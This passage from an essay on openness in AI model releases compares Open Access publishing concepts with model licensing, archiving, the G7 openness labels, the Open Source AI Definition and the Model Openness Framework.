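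A condition on grants would still reach only a small part of what people use, because public and non-profit money pays for few of the popular models. Such a condition covers much more of the scientific literature, since research grants pay for a large share of it. Tan and colleagues compared monthly downloads from Hugging Face in May 2025. One of Meta's small Llama models had about 6 million, the Pythia models of the non-profit EleutherAI had 900,000, and a comparable OLMo model had 29,000. They propose that governments pay for running open models as well as training them.

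Public funding can also bring the intermediary back. University researchers in Germany developed the image generator Stable Diffusion with the companies Runway and Stability AI, and Stability AI supplied much of the computing power. When Runway posted version 1.5 on the Hub in October 2022, Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, but soon withdrew the request. Commenters in the discussion *Legal issue(s)* disagreed about which company had the right to publish it. A university that trains a model with a commercial partner may be in the same position as an author who has signed a publisher's contract, and a condition its funder had set beforehand would help it in the same way.

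### Who may post a copy

A Green publisher, in Harnad's first sense, allows other people to post the work. The nearest equivalent in AI is a developer whose licence allows others to redistribute the model. In both cases, the person who posts the copy does not own the rights and needs the owner's permission.

Other people often post copies. On the day Meta released Muse Glimmer, Hugging Face mentioned that the company Unsloth was releasing its own "quantised" versions, which store each weight less precisely so that the model takes up less memory. By Hugging Face's figures, developers unaffiliated with a company or institution accounted for 17% of all downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. Many of them quantise, adapt and repost other people's models. The Hub lists more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family.

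The comparison with Green is most useful here, but the scale differs. An author deposits one manuscript of one article, while intermediaries distribute thousands of copies and variants of a popular model. Many users get the version they run on their computer from one of these intermediaries rather than from the developer.

The permissions attached to a copy can depend on where someone gets it. Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence. NVIDIA also offers the model on its own website, where a trial agreement covers the service and a separate NVIDIA agreement covers use of the model. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), anyone who makes a repository public on the Hub gives every other user a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to copy and adapt its contents through the site, but a model that comes with its own licence is meant to stay under that licence.

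A general right to repost models would harm people in a way that reposting papers never did. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, changed its policy on models that imitate real people, and researchers at the University of Zurich found that it deleted at least 50,000 of them. Most carried the name of a female celebrity or a minor internet personality. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users then re-uploaded over 5,000 to Hugging Face to archive them. These users were preserving and sharing copies, as a repository does, but the people depicted had good reason to want them to stop.

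### Who has to keep it

Without a preserved copy, users depend on whoever hosts the model. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined what happened to open-source applications when companies shut down the hosted models they relied on. Human coders reviewed changes that developers made after a shutdown and found that something had broken in 63% of cases for Anthropic's models, 29% for Google's and 19% for OpenAI's. Some applications failed without anyone noticing, including one meant to identify dog breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

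A downloaded copy of a model avoids this problem, but somebody must have made one, and no one is obliged to keep it where others can find it. After Stability AI's pages for Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1 disappeared from the Hub, people in a forum thread titled *Stable Diffusion 2.1* pointed users who missed the model to copies that strangers had uploaded. Runway deleted its pages, including the one for version 1.5, in August 2024, and a community copy took their place. 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, a brief post on a small site, describes users sharing mirrors after Microsoft took down three image models.

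It is hard to tell how common this is. The only available figure comes from *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024), which sampled 379 models for another purpose and could not open three of them. Their owners may have deleted or just renamed them. That is under 1%, but presumably over a short period, so the share lost over ten years could be much larger.

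Popular models tend to survive deletion because someone has a copy. Machine Learning Backup, a volunteer group on the Hub, reposts models whose creators have deleted them. Models that few people wanted are at more risk, though a historian of AI in 2050 might want to study them. About half of the models on the Hub have fewer than 200 downloads in total. Interest in a model usually peaks almost at once and lasts about six weeks on average, according to research by Choksi and colleagues (2025) that Hugging Face cites.

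Hugging Face serves partly as an archive but has not promised to be one. Its 2022 terms allow it to remove a model at its own discretion if it has a concern, and to change or end the service without notice. It publishes the takedown notices it receives, but its own removals have been less consistent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the company had deleted models that imitated the Chinese president's singing but kept similar models of Joe Biden.

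Free storage on the Hub is "best-effort". In *Storage limits*, Hugging Face asks people to upload large models only if they are useful to the community, as shown by likes or downloads, for instance. That is a sensible way to ration free space, but an archive also has to keep things that hardly anyone currently wants.

The Hub does offer something close to the deposit that the Bethesda statement called for, because an uploader can request a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals give to articles. Hugging Face's *Digital Object Identifier (DOI)* explains that models with a DOI "are intended to persist perpetually", and that owners can delete, rename or hide them only by applying to the company's support staff. Staff have lifted this restriction for at least one dataset owner who sent an email. Requesting a DOI is voluntary, but a funder could already require it of grantees at no cost,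 and would get most of what the literal reading of Green failed to provide.

Some scientists already use a repository with a firmer commitment. The *Les Houches guide to reusable ML models in LHC analyses* (2023), which particle physicists wrote for their colleagues, recommends Zenodo, an archive based at the CERN laboratory, for trained models too large for the field's own database. But most of the physicists' models are far smaller than a modern language model.

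An archive could store even a very large model cheaply. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 2.8 terabytes. Hugging Face sells extra public storage at $12 per terabyte a month, so keeping one copy would cost about $34 a month. Serving it to the public would cost more, and running it would cost far more still, but an archive doesn't have to do either.

Keeping the files may not keep the model usable. *Bolo* (2026) tested models with above-average downloads on the Hub by trying to run them with the code in Hugging Face's official documentation. Many failed with various errors, and no single fix worked for all of them. *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025) argues that preserving an AI model also means preserving its training data, infrastructure and supporting software, and calls the work on this so far modest.

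Legal deposit, which is older than Open Access, may be a better precedent for this last job. Many countries require publishers to send a copy of each new book to a national library. The duty falls on the publisher, who usually controls the rights, so the same rule would suit a company that owns its model. The library doesn't have to give the book away, so a developer could comply without losing its product. Such a law would have to survive objections that book publishers have already raised. In 2023 a US appeals court held that the government could not demand free physical copies from a small publisher under threat of fines, because that was taking its property without paying for it.

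## Permission to reuse: gratis and libre applied to model licences

A person who has a copy of a model still needs to know what she may do with it. For articles, Suber distinguished gratis access, which has no price, from libre access, which also has fewer permission barriers. In May 2026 the G7 governments proposed four labels for AI models. Two of them cover nearly all the well-known downloadable models and differ only in what the licence permits.

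### The four G7 labels

The G7's digital and technology ministers published their "Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language" in Paris on 29 May 2026. It is a "non-binding reference" for regulators, companies, researchers and anyone else who describes AI as open. It does not change national or international law, so a company can call any model "open" without breaking a G7 rule.

The G7 ministers mainly want people to stop using "open" without explanation. They treat openness as a spectrum that depends on at least five elements: use restrictions, weights, deployment code, training code and training data. Use restrictions differ from the other four because a developer makes a model more open by leaving them out. The ministers then define four labels, all for models released free of charge.

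| Label | Weights and deployment code | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Required | Required | All of it | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Required | Required | All of it, or detailed information about any part that the developer cannot legally or technically share | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Required | Not required | Not required | Open source |
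| Weights Available AI | Required | Not required | Not required | One that restricts use, for example by purpose, place or type of business |

The glossary defines an open source licence as one that permits "use, inspection, modification, and redistribution without restrictions". Few licences would meet this definition if it were read literally, because even the most permissive ones require people to keep the copyright notice. In practice, readers will probably rely on the two lists of recognised licences that the glossary links to, one kept by the Open Source Initiative and the other by the GNU project, which is part of the free software movement.

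The initiative also helped to write the document. The Open Source Initiative (2026) reports that its staff worked on it for three months and took part in the negotiations, online and in Paris. The ministers' conditions on training data differ somewhat from those in the initiative's own definition of open source AI. The two agree on licences, which is unsurprising because the initiative keeps the licence list.

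RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* applied the labels to 68 prominent models. It classed 28 as closed, 20 as Weights Available and 20 as Open Weights, and none qualified for either of the top two labels. RedMonk left out models that publish their data and training code, such as OLMo, because they were not competitive with the rest. By late summer it was tracking 96 models, and the share that were open in some way had fallen from 59% to 51%, though this may only reflect which models it had added.

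### Where gratis and libre fall

The G7's boundary between its two lower labels, Weights Available and Open Weights, falls inside libre rather than between gratis and libre. A Weights Available licence that lets people modify a model and share the result removes permission barriers, even if it bars a few very large firms. Suber would have called it libre, as he did CC BY-NC, which bars commercial use. The boundary separates partial permissions from the nearly complete ones in the Budapest definition, and is about where some activists in 2012 wanted "libre" to begin.

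Weights posted without a licence are closer to gratis and resemble bronze articles. Anyone can download them for free, but the owner has granted no further permission. None of the four G7 labels fits them, because each requires a licence. Hugging Face's terms give its users some rights, but these apply only through the site, so a business would be unwise to rely on them to build a product on such a model.

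| Terms of a free release | Suber's term | G7 label |
|---|---|---|
| No licence | Gratis | None |
| Users may run the model to evaluate it, and nothing else | Gratis | Weights Available |
| Users may modify and share the model, except very large firms | Libre | Weights Available |
| MIT or Apache 2.0, two standard open source licences | Libre, and close to the Budapest definition | Open Weights |

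Each scheme lacks the other's most important distinction. A user cannot tell from the label "Weights Available" whether she may modify the model, or from "libre" whether she may sell what she makes with it.

Many model licences also give some people more permissions than others, depending on how large their business is or where they live. The same file can therefore be libre for a hospital in Ohio but off limits to a software company in Lyon. Suber had no reason to consider this for articles, because a Creative Commons licence gives every reader the same permissions.

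### Six licences compared

These differences come from particular clauses, and the table compares six licences that developers have used for well-known models.

| Licence | Running the model | Modifying and redistributing it | Training other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Anyone, for any purpose | Yes, with the copyright notice and licence text | No limit |
| Apache 2.0 | Anyone, for any purpose | Yes, with notices and a statement of changes | No limit |
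| Qwen (Alibaba) | Commercial products with over 100 million monthly users need a further licence | Yes | Derivative models allowed |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Large hosting businesses need a separate agreement for commercial use | Yes, with the copyright notice and licence text | No separate limit |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Firms with over 700 million monthly users need a further licence, and a policy bans certain uses | Yes, with a notice, except for some models in the EU | The new model's name must begin with "Llama" |
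| DeepSeek V3 | Not for military use or a dozen or so other purposes | Yes, but the same bans apply | Derivative models allowed, with the same bans |

The MIT licence is only a few paragraphs long. Its main grant lets anyone "deal in the Software without restriction", including by selling copies. That wording is quoted here from a licence based on MIT, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces in *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. Apache 2.0 is longer, mostly because it deals with patents.

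Alibaba uses Apache 2.0 for most Qwen models and its own licence for some of the larger ones. The Qwen licence permits almost everything people usually want to do, as long as they have fewer than 100 million users. This limit affects very few companies, but they include most of those that could compete with Alibaba.

Llama 4 has all three kinds of restriction that the G7 gives as examples of Weights Available terms: commercial, use-case and geographical. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* applies the commercial restriction only to firms that had more than 700 million users in the month before Llama 4 came out, so a start-up that passes that number later does not have to ask Meta for permission. In effect, the restriction excludes a few existing rivals, which the licence does not name.

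Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* restricts use by location. People who live in the European Union, and companies based there, get no rights in Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. A Spanish company may not build anything with these models, but its staff may use an American product that contains them. The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models* reports that Meta blamed the restriction on uncertainty about the EU's AI Act.

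Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 starts with the MIT grant and adds two conditions. Under the licence text published with *Kimi-K3* on the Hub, companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement before they use K3 "for any commercial purpose", not just for hosting. Amazon, which sells access to models through its cloud business, would therefore need an agreement to put K3 into a shopping assistant. A bank of any size that doesn't sell access to models would only have to display the name "Kimi K3" in a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions.

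Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2, had only a display condition of this kind, and people disagree about how to classify its licence. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licence texts, files it under "Permissive". RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* considers it neither open source nor MIT, although Moonshot called it a "Modified MIT License". The licence was very generous by Open Access standards, since Budapest expected users to credit authors, and Moonshot asked for prominent credit only from its most successful users. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot with honesty about the stricter K3 terms, because the company dropped the reference to MIT and consistently calls the model "open weight" instead of "open source".

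DeepSeek's licence for V3 limits what anyone may do with the model. It forbids military use "in any way", fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, and spreading verifiable falsehoods to harm others. It also forbids generating "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements", which is hard to interpret for anyone outside the country whose regulators DeepSeek had in mind.

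Lawyers call these behavioural-use clauses. The Bethesda statement on Open Access set a small precedent for them by allowing reuse for "any responsible purpose", though it did not list irresponsible purposes. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) studies an online tool that assembles such a licence from 10 compulsory and 15 optional clauses. People used it to make 308 licences in 14 months, most often for research-only releases. They often chose clauses against disinformation but were less likely to choose clauses about warfare or physical injury, perhaps because they found it hard to imagine a text generator injuring anyone.

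Developers have not settled on whether to use these clauses. DeepSeek released its next well-known model, R1, under the MIT licence. The makers of Stable Diffusion started with behavioural limits, switched to an open source licence and then returned to behavioural limits. Governments are inconsistent too. According to McDuff and colleagues, PEReN, the French state's centre of expertise on digital regulation, prefers very open models whose licences forbid unethical uses. But the G7 document, adopted under a French presidency, gives any model with such a licence the lowest of its four labels.

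### Permission to train other models

Copyright does not protect ideas, so anyone who reads an article may use its ideas in their own article, and Open Access licences never had to permit this. The nearest equivalent for a model is training another model on its output, which developers often try to control because the new model may compete with theirs.

The strictest of the better-known licences, xAI's for Grok 2, forbids using the model or its output to train any other general-purpose model. Others require users to publicise the original model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, requires anyone who uses its model to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve" a model for release to start the new model's name with "MiniMax". A developer who used both Llama 4 and MiniMax to improve a model could not obey both licences, because Llama 4's requires the name to start with "Llama".

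Even a licence with no clause about training can leave people unsure whether its conditions cover a model they train. When Kimi K2 came out, Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked what would happen if he used it only to clean a dataset and then trained his own model on the result. The display condition applied if a product "used" K2 or a "derivative work" of it, and Duan, who researches model licences, could not tell whether it would cover his model. He described the trend of modifying open source licences as "a quagmire of legal noncompliance".

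Some permissions can also change after the download. The Grok 2 licence is revocable, whereas DeepSeek's is perpetual and irrevocable, as the Bethesda Statement required for articles. Llama 4's licence incorporates a list of banned uses that Meta keeps on a separate web page. Anyone who relies on such a licence should save both texts when they download the model.

### How many models have a licence

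Most models on the Hub have no licence. The best-known figure comes from *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (Toscano, 2025), which found no licence for nearly 60% of about 20,000 models whose names or descriptions included the word "open".

Toscano admits that the sample was noisy, because a search for "open" also finds models that only have the word in their names. He estimated that the sample covered about 10% of the Hub, but it would be closer to 1% based on the 1.7 million models that McDuff and colleagues counted there in the same year. Two much larger counts still found similar results.

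| Count | Models examined | Without a licence | Open source licences, as a share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toscano, 2025 | About 20,000 with "open" in the name or description | Nearly 60% | About two-thirds, counting only Apache 2.0 and MIT |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | 1.7 million | About 62% | 61.5% |
| RedMonk, 2026 | About 2.9 million | Almost 70% | Over two-thirds |

The Hub gained about 1.2 million models between the second and third counts, and roughly three-quarters of these must have had no licence. McDuff and colleagues also found that 12.1% of licensed models had behavioural-use clauses in their licences.

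These figures exaggerate the problem for most users, because each count gives a student's abandoned experiment the same weight as Llama 4. Large developers seldom omit the licence. Toscano's project also looked at 2,028 models from seven of them, including Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, and only about 8% had none. A missing licence matters most to people looking for a model that a large company is unlikely to have made, such as one for a rare language or a medical speciality.

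The counts also rely on the licence each developer declares. RedMonk knows of developers who trained models with Llama and then released them under Apache 2.0. They had no right to do that, since nobody can grant permissions they don't have. The same rule applies to article repositories, but a repository usually knows which publisher to ask. Someone who downloads the fourth model in a chain of derivatives sees an Apache licence and has little reason to check the licences of the other three.

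Nobody seems to have measured how often restrictions get lost in this way, and Toscano lists it as future work. Such losses could be common, because most of the models in his sample were adaptations of existing ones.

### Copyright in weights

Creative Commons licences work because nobody doubts that an article has a copyright. The law gives its author control over copying and adaptation, and she gives up some of that control through the licence. Readers who exceed the licence infringe the copyright, even if they got the article from a friend and never agreed to its terms.

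Model weights may not be protected by copyright. Copyright protects what people create, and weights are numbers set by an algorithm during training. People choose the data and design the training, which may or may not be enough for copyright to apply. RedMonk points out that open source licences depend on copyright, so they cannot govern weights that have none. It adds that companies which object to others training on their models' output generally allege a breach of their terms of service, because their copyright claims would be weaker.

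If there is no copyright in the weights, a licence can still work as a contract, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a student accepts Meta's terms, downloads Llama 4 and posts the weights elsewhere without the licence. A company in Lyon that downloads them from there has not agreed to those terms. Meta could sue the student, who probably couldn't pay damages, but it would have trouble stopping the company. Meta would still own the copyright in the accompanying code and documentation, but the company could replace these with its own.

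Whether copyright covers model weights makes little practical difference for models under the MIT licence. Users have permission if it does and need none if it does not, though in the second case they might no longer have to keep the licence notice. The question matters much more for restrictive licences. A court could rule that copyright does not cover the weights, and anybody could then use a Weights Available model for anything, as long as they obtained it from someone other than the developer.

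The change would be greatest for models without a licence, of which there are about two million on the Hub. They are gratis at best if copyright covers their weights, but if neither copyright nor any other right applies, they are as libre as an article whose copyright has expired.

McDuff and colleagues note that no court has tested behavioural-use clauses. Even a legally valid clause may be hard to enforce. Software can detect licensed code in a company's product, but it can't easily detect whether someone is using a model to deceive people. McDuff and colleagues suggest marking models or their output so that developers can trace them, and giving the public somewhere to report violations, but they concede that no workable tracing method exists yet.

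Clauses aimed at large businesses are easier to enforce, because few companies are big enough to be covered and those that sell access to a model have to advertise it. On the day Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, seven providers were offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* reports that American companies have been signing the agreements the licence requires. It also sees a risk for Moonshot that American sanctions on the company could make these agreements illegal, since signing a contract, unlike downloading free weights, involves dealing with the developer.

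So the restrictions that protect a developer's income are likely to work better than those that protect the public. A licence may do little to prevent misuse, because the people most likely to misuse a model are also the least likely to read the licence.

### OpenMDW, a licence written for models

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many large open source projects, has tried to write a licence that works whichever rights turn out to exist. It published OpenMDW, short for "open model, data and weights", in 2025 and version 1.1 on 28 May 2026, the day before the G7 document. In *For Approval*, the foundation's application to the Open Source Initiative, Dolan (2026) says that part of the demand came from academics who wanted to follow the Model Openness Framework but found it complicated to choose one licence for their code, another for their data and perhaps a third for the weights.

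OpenMDW covers the model and everything the developer supplies with it. It permits people to deal in all of this "without restriction" under any copyright, patent, database or trade secret rights that may apply to it, so users do not have to know which of these rights apply to weights. They must keep the licence text and notices when they share the model. They may use its output for any purpose, including training a competing model.

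Nvidia had put 19 of its models under version 1.1 of OpenMDW by August. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), a post on the licence's own website, counted 48 releases from 12 publishers under either version. That is very few compared with Apache 2.0, but the releases include large Nvidia models that people use.

Most of the difficulty in the review concerned what happens when somebody sues. Under Apache 2.0, a user loses her patent licence if she claims in court that the software infringes her patent. OpenMDW 1.1 ends all her rights under the licence if she claims in court that the model or anything supplied with it infringes a patent or a copyright, unless the other side sued first.

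Richard Fontana (2026), a lawyer at Red Hat, gave an example in the same email discussion. An open source programmer discovers that a model was trained on her code and produces code very like it. If she sues, she loses the right to use the model and any software that came with it. Fontana called this "unlike any OSI-approved license I can think of". In another message, he added that the clause might break the initiative's rule against licences that restrict other software distributed alongside the licensed work. Later in *For Approval*, the foundation answered that the initiative had already approved licences with broad termination clauses.

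The clause would rarely matter for an ordinary program, because few users have any claim against its authors. But developers train models on the work of very large numbers of people, many of whom never agreed to it. Some of the people whose work was used will want to use the model, and under the clause they must choose between using it and going to court.

Pamela Chestek (2026), who also practises law in this field, objected to a different part of OpenMDW, which makes users responsible for clearing any rights other people have in the material. She feared that a user could lose the licence, and possibly their whole business, for failing to perform "an impossible task". The foundation replied, in a further message in *For Approval*, that the passage only settles who bears the risk, and offered to explain this in its published guidance. It saw less value in rewording the licence, because models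 already released keep their original licence text.

McCoy Smith, a lawyer whom Fontana quotes, says the initiative applies both its software definition and its AI definition to licences of this kind. Dolan asked for no special treatment and accepted that OpenMDW had to qualify as an ordinary software licence, since anyone can take the code out of a release and use it without the model. The initiative's mailing list archive, *August 2026 Archives by thread*, holds 102 messages from the second half of that month, and the argument was still going on when the month ended. RedMonk thought the objections might still cause the application to fail.

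The decision also affects the G7 labels. RedMonk sorted models by whether the initiative had approved their licence. By that test, a model under OpenMDW is Weights Available, alongside Llama 4, until the initiative approves that licence. But the G7 reserves that label for licences that restrict use, and OpenMDW does not. Nvidia's models may therefore fit neither of the two lower labels, even though their users have more freedom than users of Meta's models.

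## Completeness: weights, code and training data

A licence covers only what a developer chooses to release. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive, but not the training data or training code.

Green and Gold can't describe how complete a release is, because both terms refer to ways of delivering a single finished work. Readers get the whole article by either route, but a model can be released by either route without the code and data used to make it.

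### The parallel with research data

The closest scholarly equivalent to asking for these is the demand that researchers publish their data. The Berlin Declaration included such data in open access, but the campaign to publish it is usually called "open data". According to *The Model Openness Framework*, researchers in many fields used to keep their data secret, which made results hard to reproduce. Open clinical trial records, genomes and climate data have since contributed to a good deal of new research.

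Withholding a model's training data limits checking in much the same way as withholding an article's dataset. A user can still run the model but cannot find out what it learned from, just as a reader can understand the article but cannot rerun its analysis.

The comparison with research data works less well for ownership. A research team has usually collected its own data, and can publish it once it has protected the privacy of the people involved. The developer of a language model has mostly copied text that other people wrote, and the law may allow it to train on that text but not to distribute copies. Nobel and colleagues also connect secrecy about data with the many copyright lawsuits against OpenAI, since a developer that publishes its training data shows possible claimants what to sue over. Publication would also let competitors train on the same data. Mistral, a French developer, refused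 even to give details about the data behind Mistral 7B, "due to the highly competitive nature of the field".

Publishing the dataset may not be enough either. Developers often use smaller models to filter and rank the raw text, and many of those models are private. An outsider can then see which pages the developer kept but not why it threw the others away.

### The Open Source AI Definition

When the Open Source Initiative extended its software definition to AI, it had to decide how much of a model's weights, code and training data to require. The software definition requires a program to come with its source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes, but nobody had settled what that form was for a model.

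Version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition, which the initiative unveiled in 2024, starts from four freedoms. Anyone may use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must supply three things:

- the weights;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data and all the settings;
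- "data information", which is a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

The description must cover all the data, including any the developer cannot share. It must explain where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list the publicly available data and the data that third parties supply or sell, and say where to get each.

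The same requirements apply when a developer releases only part of a system and calls that part open source. "Open source weights" must therefore come with the training code and the data information, whereas the G7's "Open Weights AI" requires neither, a difference few readers would guess from the two phrases.

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains why a description of the training data can replace the data itself. Privacy law protects medical records, and much Indigenous knowledge has its own protections. Text may be in the public domain in one country and under copyright in another. If open source AI had to publish all its training data, the initiative argues, it would be limited to a tiny niche of systems trained only on open data, while proprietary developers trained on whatever they could get. A good description would let a hospital build a dataset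 with the same structure from its own patients' records. Someone who distrusted the private data could leave it out and retrain on the rest.

The initiative also denies that training data is a model's equivalent of source code. People write the Linux kernel line by line and anyone can reliably rebuild it from its source, but even a model's own developers have trouble repeating a training run. Volunteers who analysed existing systems for the initiative judged the code for training and data processing to be more important than the data when modifying a model.

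This was the most contested part of the text. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* acknowledges "a heated debate" over the section. Critics wanted all the training data and argued that anything less would sacrifice transparency, security and the ability to reproduce a system.

The initiative's documents differ on what training data developers must share. According to its FAQ, they must share any data that is free to copy and redistribute. The definition itself requires only a list of public data and where to find it. Nobel and colleagues describe the definition as requiring training data under a permissive licence, which is stricter than either document. The difference between sharing data and listing it matters because a developer could satisfy the definition with a list of web addresses, and in ten years half of them might no longer lead to the data.

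Before publishing the definition, the initiative had volunteers try it on real models:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder, T5 |
| Would probably pass under a different licence | BLOOM, StarCoder2, Falcon |
| Failed, because of missing components, restrictive terms or both | Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2, Mixtral |

These results are not certificates, because the Open Source Initiative reviews licences and other legal terms but says it will not review individual AI systems, just as it does not review software projects. So no official body decides whether a description of the data is detailed enough, which is probably the hardest part of the definition to judge.

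The definition is under discussion again. In All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), a conference session, the Open Source Initiative promised news of recommendations to its board for an updated version. A year later it held the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future, which its *Open Source AI Salon* announced as a chance to "shape its practical application". Version 1.0 was still the current text when the initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) reported on that meeting in November.

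### The Model Openness Framework

The Linux Foundation's researchers and their co-authors use "openness" only for the licence on each component, and "completeness" for how many components the developer releases. They adopted "completeness" because "open" had come to mean too many things. A company that calls its model open might mean that the licence is permissive, that the public can download the files, that the data comes with them or that the documentation is thorough.

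*The Model Openness Framework* sorts its components into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below. The lowest, Class III ("Open Model"), requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, test results, and short summaries of the model and its data. Class II ("Open Tooling") adds the code for training, running and testing the model. Class I ("Open Science") adds the training data, the code that processed it and the weights saved at earlier stages of training.

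The Open Source AI Definition falls between the top two classes.

| Component | Class III | Class II | Open Source AI Definition | Class I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Code to run the model | Not required | Required | Required | Required |
| Training code | Not required | Required | Required | Required |
| Code that processed the data | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
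| Description of the data | A summary | A summary | Enough to build an equivalent system | A summary |
| Training data | Not required | Not required | A list of where to find what others can obtain | Required |
| Weights from earlier in training | Not required | Not required | Optional | Required |

A Class III model would fail the definition, although the framework calls it open. A medical model trained partly on private records could meet the definition but would have trouble reaching Class I. Class III also resembles the G7's Open Weights AI, but it requires documents and not the code for running the model, whereas the G7 requires that code and no documents.

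The framework does not count a required component if its licence is restrictive, and if that component is the weights, the model is not open at all. Class I makes an exception for training data, which it accepts "under any form of license" or with none. In Suber's terms, the data may be merely gratis, while everything else must be libre and close to the Budapest definition. This concession is sensible because a developer cannot license text it did not write.

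The framework draws mainly on open science, the broader movement to share every stage of research, from which it takes the idea of completeness. It draws less on Open Access, which it treats as one of several related movements and describes mainly as free reading without subscriptions. Its most direct use of Open Access is a rule that developers who leave their technical report out of the release must put it on a permanent open access platform. The framework also calls "open access" a misnomer for models whose licences restrict use, because it holds that the term belongs to documents without paywalls. Nobel and colleagues used "open-access AI" for such models.

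Developers classify their own models with a free online tool, and anyone who thinks a developer has exaggerated can file a dispute. The only penalty is damage to the developer's reputation.

### A ranking of models and a list of components

The European Open Source AI Index classifies systems itself. It assesses 15 features, grouped under availability, documentation and access. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who run the index, began in July 2023 with a public table of chatbots that their makers called open. They regard openness as "gradient", since some systems are more open than others, and "composite", since it has several elements. They compare it to press freedom, which researchers also measure by combining political, legal and social conditions.

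Dingemanse and Liesenfeld use OLMo and Meta's Llama 3.3 to illustrate the two ends of the scale. Both developers call their models open source. OLMo comes with its data, code and documentation. Little of Llama is open except the weights, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld call "the most inscrutable component". The index of 27 August 2026 has over 120 entries and appears to list them from most to least open. YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese university, is first, the Swiss model Apertus is second and OLMo 3 is fourth. Llama 3.3 is near the bottom, a little above Grok 2.

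OpenAI's gpt-oss is about halfway down the index's ranking. A model with good documentation and no released data could rank there, and so could one with all its data released and a bad licence, just as a text miner could learn little about a journal from a score of 60. But the index also shows the evidence for each feature and lets users filter by feature, so a teacher who needs a model with published training code can ignore the ranking.

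The index's rankings sometimes disagree with the definition. CrystalCoder passed the initiative's trial, but the index ranks Crystal, apparently the same model, almost level with Llama 3.3. This may be because the index also assesses things the definition leaves out, such as how well the developer documented the model.

Nobel and colleagues extend the list of components to include some that a developer could not upload. Their eight are computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, the application that people use, and human labour. Each can range from open to closed. Data, for instance, ranges from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, through image collections that are free for non-commercial use only, to private medical records.

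Some of the additions, such as the system prompt, matter a lot to the people who use AI systems. A system prompt is a hidden instruction that the operator adds to every conversation, and it can change a chatbot's behaviour without any change to the weights. In July 2025 xAI updated the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". Even a complete release of the model would not have revealed this change. xAI now publishes its prompts, as Anthropic does.

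Nobel and colleagues applied part of their list to ten leading models. Six had public weights, but only one of these, Nvidia's Nemotron 4, also came with its training code and some of its data. All ten developers kept their current usage logs and performance figures private.

Computing power and labour are harder to include in a definition of openness. A developer can say which chips it used and whom it paid to label data, but it cannot release the chips or the labour. Both belong in an account of who controls AI, but almost no model would count as open if they were used as tests.

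### Whether openness comes in degrees

The Open Source Initiative rejects the idea that a model can be partly open. In *There are no "Degrees of Open"*, it argues that open source is about freedoms, which people either have or lack. By this standard, software is not open source if its licence forbids some uses, and neither is a model whose developer says nothing about the training data. Open source projects may differ in governance or purpose, but not in the freedoms they grant. The initiative warns that if this distinction becomes unclear, companies will keep central control "behind a façade of openness".

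The paper's historical example is weaker than its argument. During what the paper calls open source's "lost decade", large cloud companies turned open source projects into proprietary services and gave little back. But that software was fully open source and its licences allowed this, so a firmer line between open and closed would not have stopped the companies.

The initiative's definition of open source AI also depends on judgments of degree: whether a description of the data is "sufficiently detailed" and whether a rebuilt system is "substantially equivalent". A model can pass whether its developer published every document it was trained on or only a description of them. The G7 gives these two cases separate labels.

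The practical argument for a spectrum is that a single test tells people very little when almost every model fails it. No model in RedMonk's count qualified as open source, so a yes-or-no test would treat DeepSeek R1, which anyone can download and modify, the same as a model that exists only on its owner's servers. Nobel and colleagues also argue that lawmakers who think a model must be either open or closed may decide to ban open models because of their dangers, when they could set rules for particular components instead.

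A similar dispute arose over "open content", meaning teaching materials and other works that people may reuse. David Wiley argued against any sharp test in an essay summarised in EdTech Books' *Open Definitions, Specificity, and Avoiding Bright Lines*. He thought that definitions of "open" lay along a continuum, that decision-makers should have room to think about what openness was for, and that not every lesson from software applied to content.

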